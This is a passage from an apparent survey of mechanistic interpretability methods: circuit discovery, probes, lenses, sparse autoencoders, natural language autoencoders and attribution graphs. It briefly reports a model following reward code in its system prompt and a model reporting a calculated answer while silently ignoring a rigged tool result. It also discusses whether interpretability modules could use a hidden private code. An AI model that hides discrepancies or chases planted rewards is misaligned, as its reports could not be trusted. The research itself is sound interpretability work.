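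Two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges would share only about 46, so the 96 shared edges are roughly double what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe these overlaps as close to chance. The circuits overlap more in their components, at 64%, than in their edges. But each circuit includes around 70% of the components, so even random selections would overlap by more than half.

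The researchers then ran the search 20 times. Together the 20 circuits used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. However, 20 random circuits would be expected to share practically no edges. The 11 edges also achieve over 90% accuracy by themselves, so they look very much like a core.

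Three of those 11 edges reach 86.7% on their own, where guessing would give 50%. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to attention head 10.7 near the end of the model, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of any name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends evenly to every position. Since "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, it would lower the logit of "John" more. If so, this circuit gets the answer by counting names and skips most of the process that Wang and colleagues described.

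Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. When they removed any one edge from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%. These results are hard to explain together, because removing one edge from a chain should be enough to stop it from working.

When the researchers banned all three edges, the search found no circuit that exceeded 80% on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by name order into two sets, "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John". This is weak evidence that the core is dispensable, because the split makes the task easier. Within each set, the answer is always in the same place, so a circuit can copy the name in that position without detecting which name occurs twice.

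### Why so many circuits can succeed

In a hypothetical model, six edges each add 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and nothing else affects it, so the full model's difference is 6. Any three of the edges give a difference of 3, which is enough to choose "Mary" every time. Edges 1, 2 and 3 therefore form a circuit with 100% accuracy, and so do edges 4, 5 and 6, with no overlap. But saying that this model has two mechanisms would be misleading, because all six edges do the same thing at the same time.

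In this model, a search that had to match the full logit difference of 6 would keep every edge. Chen and colleagues found something similar with edge pruning. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to get the indirect object right, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A good part of the variety therefore comes from using a loose accuracy test.

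Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, the *Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis*. It has three main steps.

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects.
2. Divide the range of possible sums into small boxes. GPT-2 small has more than 10^1,900 possible circuits of 1,000 edges. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall in the same box and have nearly the same effect. If a box is crowded enough, some of the circuits in it must have little overlap.
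3. If the top answer leads by a margin γ, and a circuit changes every logit by less than γ/2, the top answer stays the same. With a lead of 3, for example, no change smaller than 1.5 per logit can reverse the order.

The counting in the second step shows that two circuits resemble each other, but they might be equally bad at the task. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's, which is most of what needs proving. Each prompt added to the test set also multiplies the number of boxes, and adding up separate effects is a rough approximation when a search removes 97% of the edges. The argument makes it unsurprising that a large model has many accurate circuits, but it doesn't establish that they are separate mechanisms.

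### How circuits vary with data and settings

Circuits also differ when researchers aren't trying to find different ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the effect's average size. The quicker estimates from edge attribution patching varied even more, with a standard deviation often larger than their average.

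The circuit found for a behaviour varies with the prompts used to find it. Across three models and three tasks, Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from fresh sets of prompts overlapped by 79% on average, and circuits from paraphrased prompts by 80%. The overlap was only 56% when they resampled the original prompts with replacement, which is called bootstrapping. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third of the originals, so it contains less information than a fresh set of the same size. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its bootstrap versions overlap by more than 80% on average.

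Changing the settings of the search can have a much larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, different ways of estimating and averaging the scores reduced overlap to as little as 7% on the indirect object task. But that figure comes from two tiny circuits, one with six edges and the other with nine, that share a single edge. Both disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap between them isn't evidence that the model has two mechanisms for the task.

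Even arbitrary details can affect which circuit ACDC finds. It has to examine the attention heads within a layer in some order, although they run in parallel. When Chen and colleagues changed only this order, they got circuits with an average of 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit.

Circuits for different tasks can also overlap heavily. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23% at the level of whole components, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, mainly because they contained largely the same MLP layers. With that method, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

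Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. So the overlap between two circuits, whether low or high, is weak evidence about whether they do the same job.

### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

A more direct test is to run one circuit on the prompts used to find another. Makou and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. They made four sets of prompts from words of different frequency in the training data, plus a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times per set on each of five open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to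 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, the edges that seemed to be for rare words were nearly as useful for common ones. Two differences had suggested that the circuits were specialised. Those for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than those for different bands, and circuits for rare words were larger in every model except the smallest. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges that set one band's circuit apart, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In the largest model, it rose by 76 points on the band itself and 73 points on the others. Adding an equal number of random edges raised it by one point.

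The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. But edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model uses one mechanism to copy words, and that ACDC picks somewhat different edges from that mechanism each time. Small differences in the prompts can determine which of several interchangeable edges ACDC keeps as it removes edges one by one.

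The looser evaluation described in the previous section hides how much the behaviour depends on edges that vary between circuits, because it also restores edges that the search rejected. It inflated the score most, by 85 points, for the strict common core in the largest model, which made that core look almost complete.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table after another. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. The researchers then ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on these six.

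| | Word frequency, five Pythia models | Two rules, six small models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap of repeated searches in one condition | 39% to 80% | 79% |
| Overlap between conditions | 37% to 76% | 21% |
| Share of the accuracy gain that carries over to other conditions | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The tests clearly detected the two mechanisms. They might still miss subtler competition between mechanisms in a model that nobody designed to have it.

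Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different frequency bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the transplanted activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation may already hold the answer. They are therefore stronger evidence that the answer has a common format than that the model reached it in the same way across bands.

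### Tasks that do contain several mechanisms

Changing word frequency alters a task only superficially, and deeper changes can give a different result. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied four tasks in complexity, syntax or subject matter. They then tested whether a circuit from one version of a task worked about as well on another version as that version's own circuit did. Of 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

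One task lists several objects and the box each is in, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between the circuits for two list positions also fell steadily as the distance between the positions increased.

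Makou and colleagues also found that their copying circuits transferred better from rare words to common ones than the reverse, but they attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That explanation doesn't work for Rai and colleagues' results because every circuit had the same share of the model's edges. Instability in the search could still account for some failures, since Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but did not repeat the searches.

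Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. When they searched on an equal mixture of addition and box prompts, they found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Almost all its edges were also in the separate circuits for the two tasks. A researcher who didn't know that the data were mixed could easily mistake it for one mechanism. They suggest grouping prompts by which edges seem to matter for each prompt, then searching for a circuit in each group.

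### One mechanism or many?

The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 does not have two independent mechanisms for finding the indirect object. If it did, each should keep working without the other. But when the researchers removed the 1,158-edge circuit, the rest of the model scored 46%, no better than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges. Removing the 1,289-edge circuit had the same effect. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or perhaps each circuit works only when the rest of the model is zeroed. Zeroing so many edges could also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task. None of these explanations supports the claim that the model has two complete mechanisms.

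A cleaner experiment would keep the edges that the two circuits share and remove only those unique to one circuit, then only those unique to the other, then both sets. Makou and colleagues likewise write that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show that a model has independent pathways. Measuring accuracy would not be enough. In the six-edge example, removing edges 1 to 3 leaves accuracy at 100%, and so does removing edges 4 to 6, although all six belong to one mechanism. Researchers would also have to test whether the two sets carry the same information and combine it in the same way.

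One approach is to choose prompts on which two possible methods give different answers. The three-edge circuit probably counts names, so it should have no clear preference if "Mary" and "John" each occur twice. When Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary" in the test described in the previous section, GPT-2 still preferred the right name 77% of the time, so the full model must do more than count. If the three-edge circuit fails on those prompts, it is sufficient for the original test but doesn't explain how the model passes it.

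Another approach compares internal activations without first describing the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) introduced a score for whether two models solve a task in the same way. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its method unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other model's. The score is near 1 if each is closer about half the time, and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

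The researchers tried this on 600 small transformers, each of which used one of six known algorithms to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of models that used the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the indirect object task, the average score was at least 0.73 within each model family (GPT-2 or Pythia) and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

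Sun and Toneva designed the score to compare whole models, but something like it might help to compare two circuits in one model. The score requires a known circuit, because researchers have to know which components they can safely alter. If the model has several accurate circuits, a component outside one of them may perform the same function in another.

### What "the circuit for X" can mean

Components in different places can do the same job because they all add to the same residual stream. Two heads that write "Mary" to it have the same effect on the output, and information can travel from one component to another directly or through a third. A search that must keep few edges removes those that aren't needed, and whether an edge is needed depends on which others have already been removed.

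A circuit found with a particular method on particular prompts is more accurately called *a* circuit for the task than *the* circuit. It is still useful because its edges can be enough to produce the behaviour, but components outside it may also play a part. Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times, keeping the edges that most runs select, and testing the result on other versions of the task. For the largest Pythia model, 73% to 79% of the edges found for a given frequency band were missing from at least one of the three runs.

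## How do researchers read what an activation represents?

A circuit search identifies components and their connections, but not what the components' activations represent. To find out, researchers have to turn thousands of numbers into something a person can understand. A probe tests for one property that researchers choose in advance, while other methods produce words or features without anyone choosing what to look for.

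### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. They run the model on 1,000 labelled reviews and save an activation *h* for each. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h means multiplying each value in the activation by a weight and adding up the results, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the probe estimates a 69% chance that this review is positive. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones, while the language model stays unchanged. To predict a quantity such as a latitude, researchers leave out σ and fit an ordinary regression.

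Every token in a review has its own activation at every layer, so researchers have to choose which ones to use. In a GPT-style model, only the last token's activation can reflect the whole review, so many researchers use that one. Others average over all the tokens. Most studies train a separate probe for each layer and compare them. Picking the best of 40 layers by test accuracy will overstate how well that layer's probe works, so the layer needs to be chosen on separate data.

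The training data matter at least as much. If most of the positive reviews are of comedies, the probe may learn to detect comedies. It would still score well on similar reviews, so finding the problem would require testing it on different ones, such as positive reviews of dramas.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising the answers. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they assigned each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. The language model can't have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

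*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These numbers are invented:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 92% | 62% | 30 points |
| With a hidden layer | 94% | 89% | 5 points |

The second probe is more accurate, but it learns nonsense labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 94% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. The linear probe's 92% is better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the activations. Hewitt and Liang found much the same pattern in real probes, where adding a hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but improved it a lot on the control task.

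### Comparing with random networks

Even a selective probe may detect something the network never learned. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many points without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and cites cases where probes, circuit searches and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

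The paper's basic remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, p is below 0.05 only if at most four of them match the real one. Twenty are enough for a basic test, since p is 0.048 (1/21) if none matches.

Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, easily beat chance at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model. A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives each word its own arbitrary vector, and the probe can learn from the labels that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.

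A third test used probes on Pythia-160M's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random versions of the model kept the trained starting vector for each token and randomized only the layers after it. Probes on the starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers improved it slightly. So the trained layers added some geographic information, but most of what the probe could read was already in the starting vectors.

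This comparison shows whether training added something, not whether the information is present. A probe can clearly predict sentiment from BERT's activations. BERT's advantage over the random networks also grew in its later layers, and it might have been statistically significant in a test with more than 1,000 sentences.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A *lens* needs no labelled examples because it uses the model's own vocabulary. The simplest version, the *logit lens*, treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it had come from the end:

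logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. The norm function rescales the activation, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position.

This works reasonably well in late layers. Earlier in the model, information may lie along directions that later layers will convert into something else, and the logit lens skips the conversion. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, puts an approximation of it back:

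J-lens = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

The fraction is a *Jacobian*, a table of how much each value in the final vector at position t′ changes when each value in the activation at position t changes slightly. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and every t′ from t onwards, which gives one matrix J per layer. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

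For example, suppose activations have only two values, and W_U uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". At layer 10 the model stores cats in the second value, and later layers swap the two. The logit lens would read the layer 10 activation h = (0, 2) as "dog". The matrix J for layer 10 swaps the values, so J h = (2, 0), and the J-lens gives "cat".

Averaging over prompts and later positions also means the top tokens aren't necessarily the next word. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Halfway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier readable layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In the last layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

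That progression is typical of the lens. In roughly the first third of the model, its output is noisy and mostly unreadable. In the last few layers, it shows the next token and closely agrees with the logit lens. It is most useful in the layers between, where the logit lens picks up much of the same content but less reliably. A third variant, the *tuned lens*, fits a matrix to match the model's final output. It tends to show the answer early and miss intermediate steps such as "nine".

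The researchers also checked that the directions behind these readings affect what the model reports. They asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

They then used a separate method to extract a vector for each concept, and split each vector into a combination of at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the combination succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the combination accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. For whole activations, the corresponding share never exceeded 10%. The J-lens therefore captures a small part of an activation that strongly affects what the model can report.

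A word's absence from the top tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. In one test, Sonnet correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top tokens. When the researchers asked Sonnet which part of speech would come next in the same passage, the word did appear. The model had evidently used the property in both cases. The basic lens also has trouble with any concept that takes more than one token to name.

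Others have begun to explain why the method works. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes lens directions in terms of how small changes to an activation affect the text the model produces. On that reading, "nine" is a word the activation tends to make the model produce, and it may not capture everything the activation represents. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that activations at most positions have little influence on one another, so averaging over all of them adds noise. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects significantly improved the lens.

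### Sparse autoencoders

Many things a model represents have no single word for them. *Sparse autoencoders*, or SAEs, learn their own dictionary of features. An SAE reads an activation h, computes a list of feature strengths f, and uses them to rebuild the activation as ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Features usually far outnumber the values in the activation, but only a few should be active at once. For example, a rebuilt activation might be 3 times the "French text" direction plus 1.5 times the "a question is coming" direction, with thousands of other features at zero.

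A standard SAE trains to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using too many features. With λ = 0.1, a reconstruction with an error of 4 and a total strength of 10 has a loss of 5. One with an error of 2 and a total strength of 40 has a loss of 6, so training pushes the SAE towards the sparser one, even though it is less accurate. λ affects which features the SAE finds, and some information is lost whatever its value.

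An SAE's features come without labels, so people, or more often language models, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and propose one. A good way to check a label is to use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Labels based on the strongest examples can be too narrow, since a feature that responds most to legal contracts may also respond weakly to a lot of other formal writing.

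The survey by Barez and colleagues covers several known faults of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some features never activate, and some duplicate each other. One feature can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Training the same SAE from a different random start can produce different features. In *absorption*, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for "words starting with S" might not activate on "snake" because the snake feature already covers it. Anyone relying on the general feature would then miss cases that its label seems to include.

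*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which SAEs also found meaningful-looking features in transformers with random weights. Some of the structure in text survives random processing, so a feature that responds only to Hebrew could reflect the input more than anything the model has learned.

### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed hopeless to label. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that view of neurons. He helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and now thinks that he and others misread it.

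The classic example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. He also blames InceptionV1's architecture for making neurons hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with later architectural improvements.

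For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a *pole*. He estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He argues that many apparent mixtures are extensions of an original job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job and on whether weak activations count.

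In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This *mixture-of-experts* model divides its neurons into groups and uses only some groups for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those groups raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The researchers found that most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but they acknowledge that some are polysemantic.

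Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Using the description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The accuracy was this high partly because the comparison passages were random, which made them easy to tell apart from passages about, for example, Colorado. Simulating the neuron token by token is harder. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with simulated values, they recovered 73% of the ablation damage that could have been recovered.

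The reaction was mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the labs knows whether it applies to models with secret architectures.

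In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, but it means that explaining a single prediction involves more neurons in a larger model, however clear each one is.

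*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for one about the Bible, where John is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They used the J-lens to interpret the neurons' outputs, so the result partly depends on the lens.

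Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not into MLP neurons. Packing them in everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers could read MLP neurons directly but would still need probes, lenses or SAEs for the residual stream.

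### Describing activations in sentences

Single words and feature labels can't express much about how concepts relate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which uses ordinary sentences instead of a dictionary of features. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a description, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the description alone.

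At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a mid-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore begin with a simpler task. They take activations from the ends of text snippets and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Then the main training begins:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes several descriptions of it.
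2. The reconstructor reads each description and produces a vector. It has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a final linear step.
3. The researchers measure the squared distance between that vector and the original activation.
4. The reconstructor trains to reduce the distance. The verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller distance. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting point helps to keep its text readable.

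The main score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The actual score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summary training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

The two modules could develop a private code that gives a good reconstruction even when the description is uninformative. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

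They also ran five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the activations should hold. The scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

The NLA's descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has read, and more training didn't reduce them much. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

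Mistakes like the Korean chronicle raise the possibility that an NLA partly guesses the input text and then describes the guess. Training encourages this because the reconstructor is built from the early layers of the same model, so it could recover much of the activation by reading the original text if the verbalizer could repeat it. The verbalizer also first learns to write summaries, and it had already reached most of its 86% score on the classification test when the main training began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests, and they use the tests only to compare NLAs.

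Better evidence comes from editing the descriptions. When Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA described a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a vector with roughly the right effect. But anyone who read the first line could have guessed "rabbit", so the experiment doesn't show that the verbalizer got the plan from the activation.

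In another experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't specify odd numbers as the output, so it probably changed something closer to the model's representation of the reward. The code was still in the prompt, though, so the NLA could have guessed at it.

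A more direct test would use information that isn't in the text. Researchers could add a randomly chosen concept to an activation and see whether the description mentions it, or compare the NLA with a language model that sees only the prompt. Until the NLA clearly outperforms that baseline, its descriptions are most useful as hypotheses to check by other means, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them.

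### Attribution graphs

Researchers use an *attribution graph* to try to trace where an activation's content came from and what it affects on one prompt. Reading the activation alone doesn't show this. The graph's nodes are features at particular layers and token positions, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The graph is like the circuits in earlier sections, except that each node has a label for what it represents.

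To build one, researchers usually replace the model's MLP layers with *transcoders*. These resemble SAEs, but an SAE rebuilds its input, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input by way of a few labelled features. With the attention patterns held at their values for the prompt, the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

edge = strength of the first feature × effect of each unit on the second feature's input

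If the first feature has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the second feature's input, the edge is 2.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to check an NLA's account of a mistake. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool. In the graph, a feature for "ends with 91" was already active while the model processed the problem, and it outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. A list of important heads or a probe for 491 would not have provided that explanation by itself.

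However, the graph describes a version of the model with its MLP layers replaced. When Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, their replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To make the two agree on a given prompt, researchers add the missing part of each MLP layer's output back in as an *error node*, which affects later features but has no label. They then prune the weaker nodes and edges because a full graph would be too large to read. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

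Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out another part of the computation. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". An attribution graph of this kind could show "Mary" passing through a name mover to the output, but it would not show why the head attended to "Mary", and selecting that name is most of the circuit's task.

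## Does the model use what a probe can read?

Information that a probe can read may have no effect on the model's answer. One reason is that components only add to the residual stream, so information stays there after the model last uses it, unless a later component cancels it out. Information can also appear too late to affect the answer.

A component can also be essential even if probes can decode little from it. It may encode the answer in a form the probes can't read, or it may matter mainly because it directs attention. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, a probe for the name "Mary" would probably detect little in the output of the S-inhibition heads, although they direct later heads' attention towards that name.

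### Counting objects

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, the October 2025 study of vision transformers, found both mismatches in one model. The 12-layer model cuts each picture into square patches, which it treats as tokens. It gives its answer from an extra token, CLS, which gathers information from the patches. The researchers fine-tuned the model on pictures of one to ten black shapes until it counted the shapes perfectly.

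They then patched activations between pairs of pictures. In one pair, the first picture had objects A and B, and the second had only A. In early layers, patching B's activation into the one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, much as drawing a second object would. In middle layers, patching only A's activation had the same effect, although A looks identical in both pictures. A's activation must therefore have carried something about the rest of the picture. Yet probes recovered little about the count from object tokens in those layers. The probes passed 90% accuracy only in the last layers, where patching those tokens no longer changed the answer.

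Probes read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers. The model may still use the earlier count, because attention heads that keep copying information from the object tokens into CLS could correct a wrong count patched in at a middle layer. The paper suggests a similar explanation but calls it preliminary.

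The object tokens seem to carry only rough information about the count in the middle layers. When the researchers patched an object from a three-object picture into a one-object picture, the model's answer rose to 2 but never to 3. The probes may also have underestimated this information, since they had only 750 training pictures, fewer than the 768 values in each activation.

### Matching brackets

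Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to track the most recent unclosed bracket, called the top of the stack. The researchers also looked for depth, which is the number of brackets currently open, and distance, which is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms.

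The main model had two layers with one attention head each. Probes could decode all three quantities to some degree. The correlation between a probe's estimate and the true value was 0.67 for depth but only 0.35 for distance, and a probe for the top of the stack was right every time. The second layer's head gave about 98% or more of its attention to the matching bracket.

The interventions gave very different results:

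| Intervention | Change in accuracy on distant pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 points |
| Block attention to a random position | −1.4 points |
| Remove the 2 dimensions that best encode distance | 0 points |
| Remove 2 random dimensions | −19.7 points |

Removing the depth directions also had no effect in the harder versions of the task. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models rely on attention to the top of the stack and don't need depth or distance, although probes can decode both.

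Their further tests make the second half of that conclusion less certain. When they removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine where the head attends, attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points, so the directions may help the head find the right bracket. But Sharma and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for this test, and removing any 8 to 32 of a model's 64 dimensions might disturb attention.

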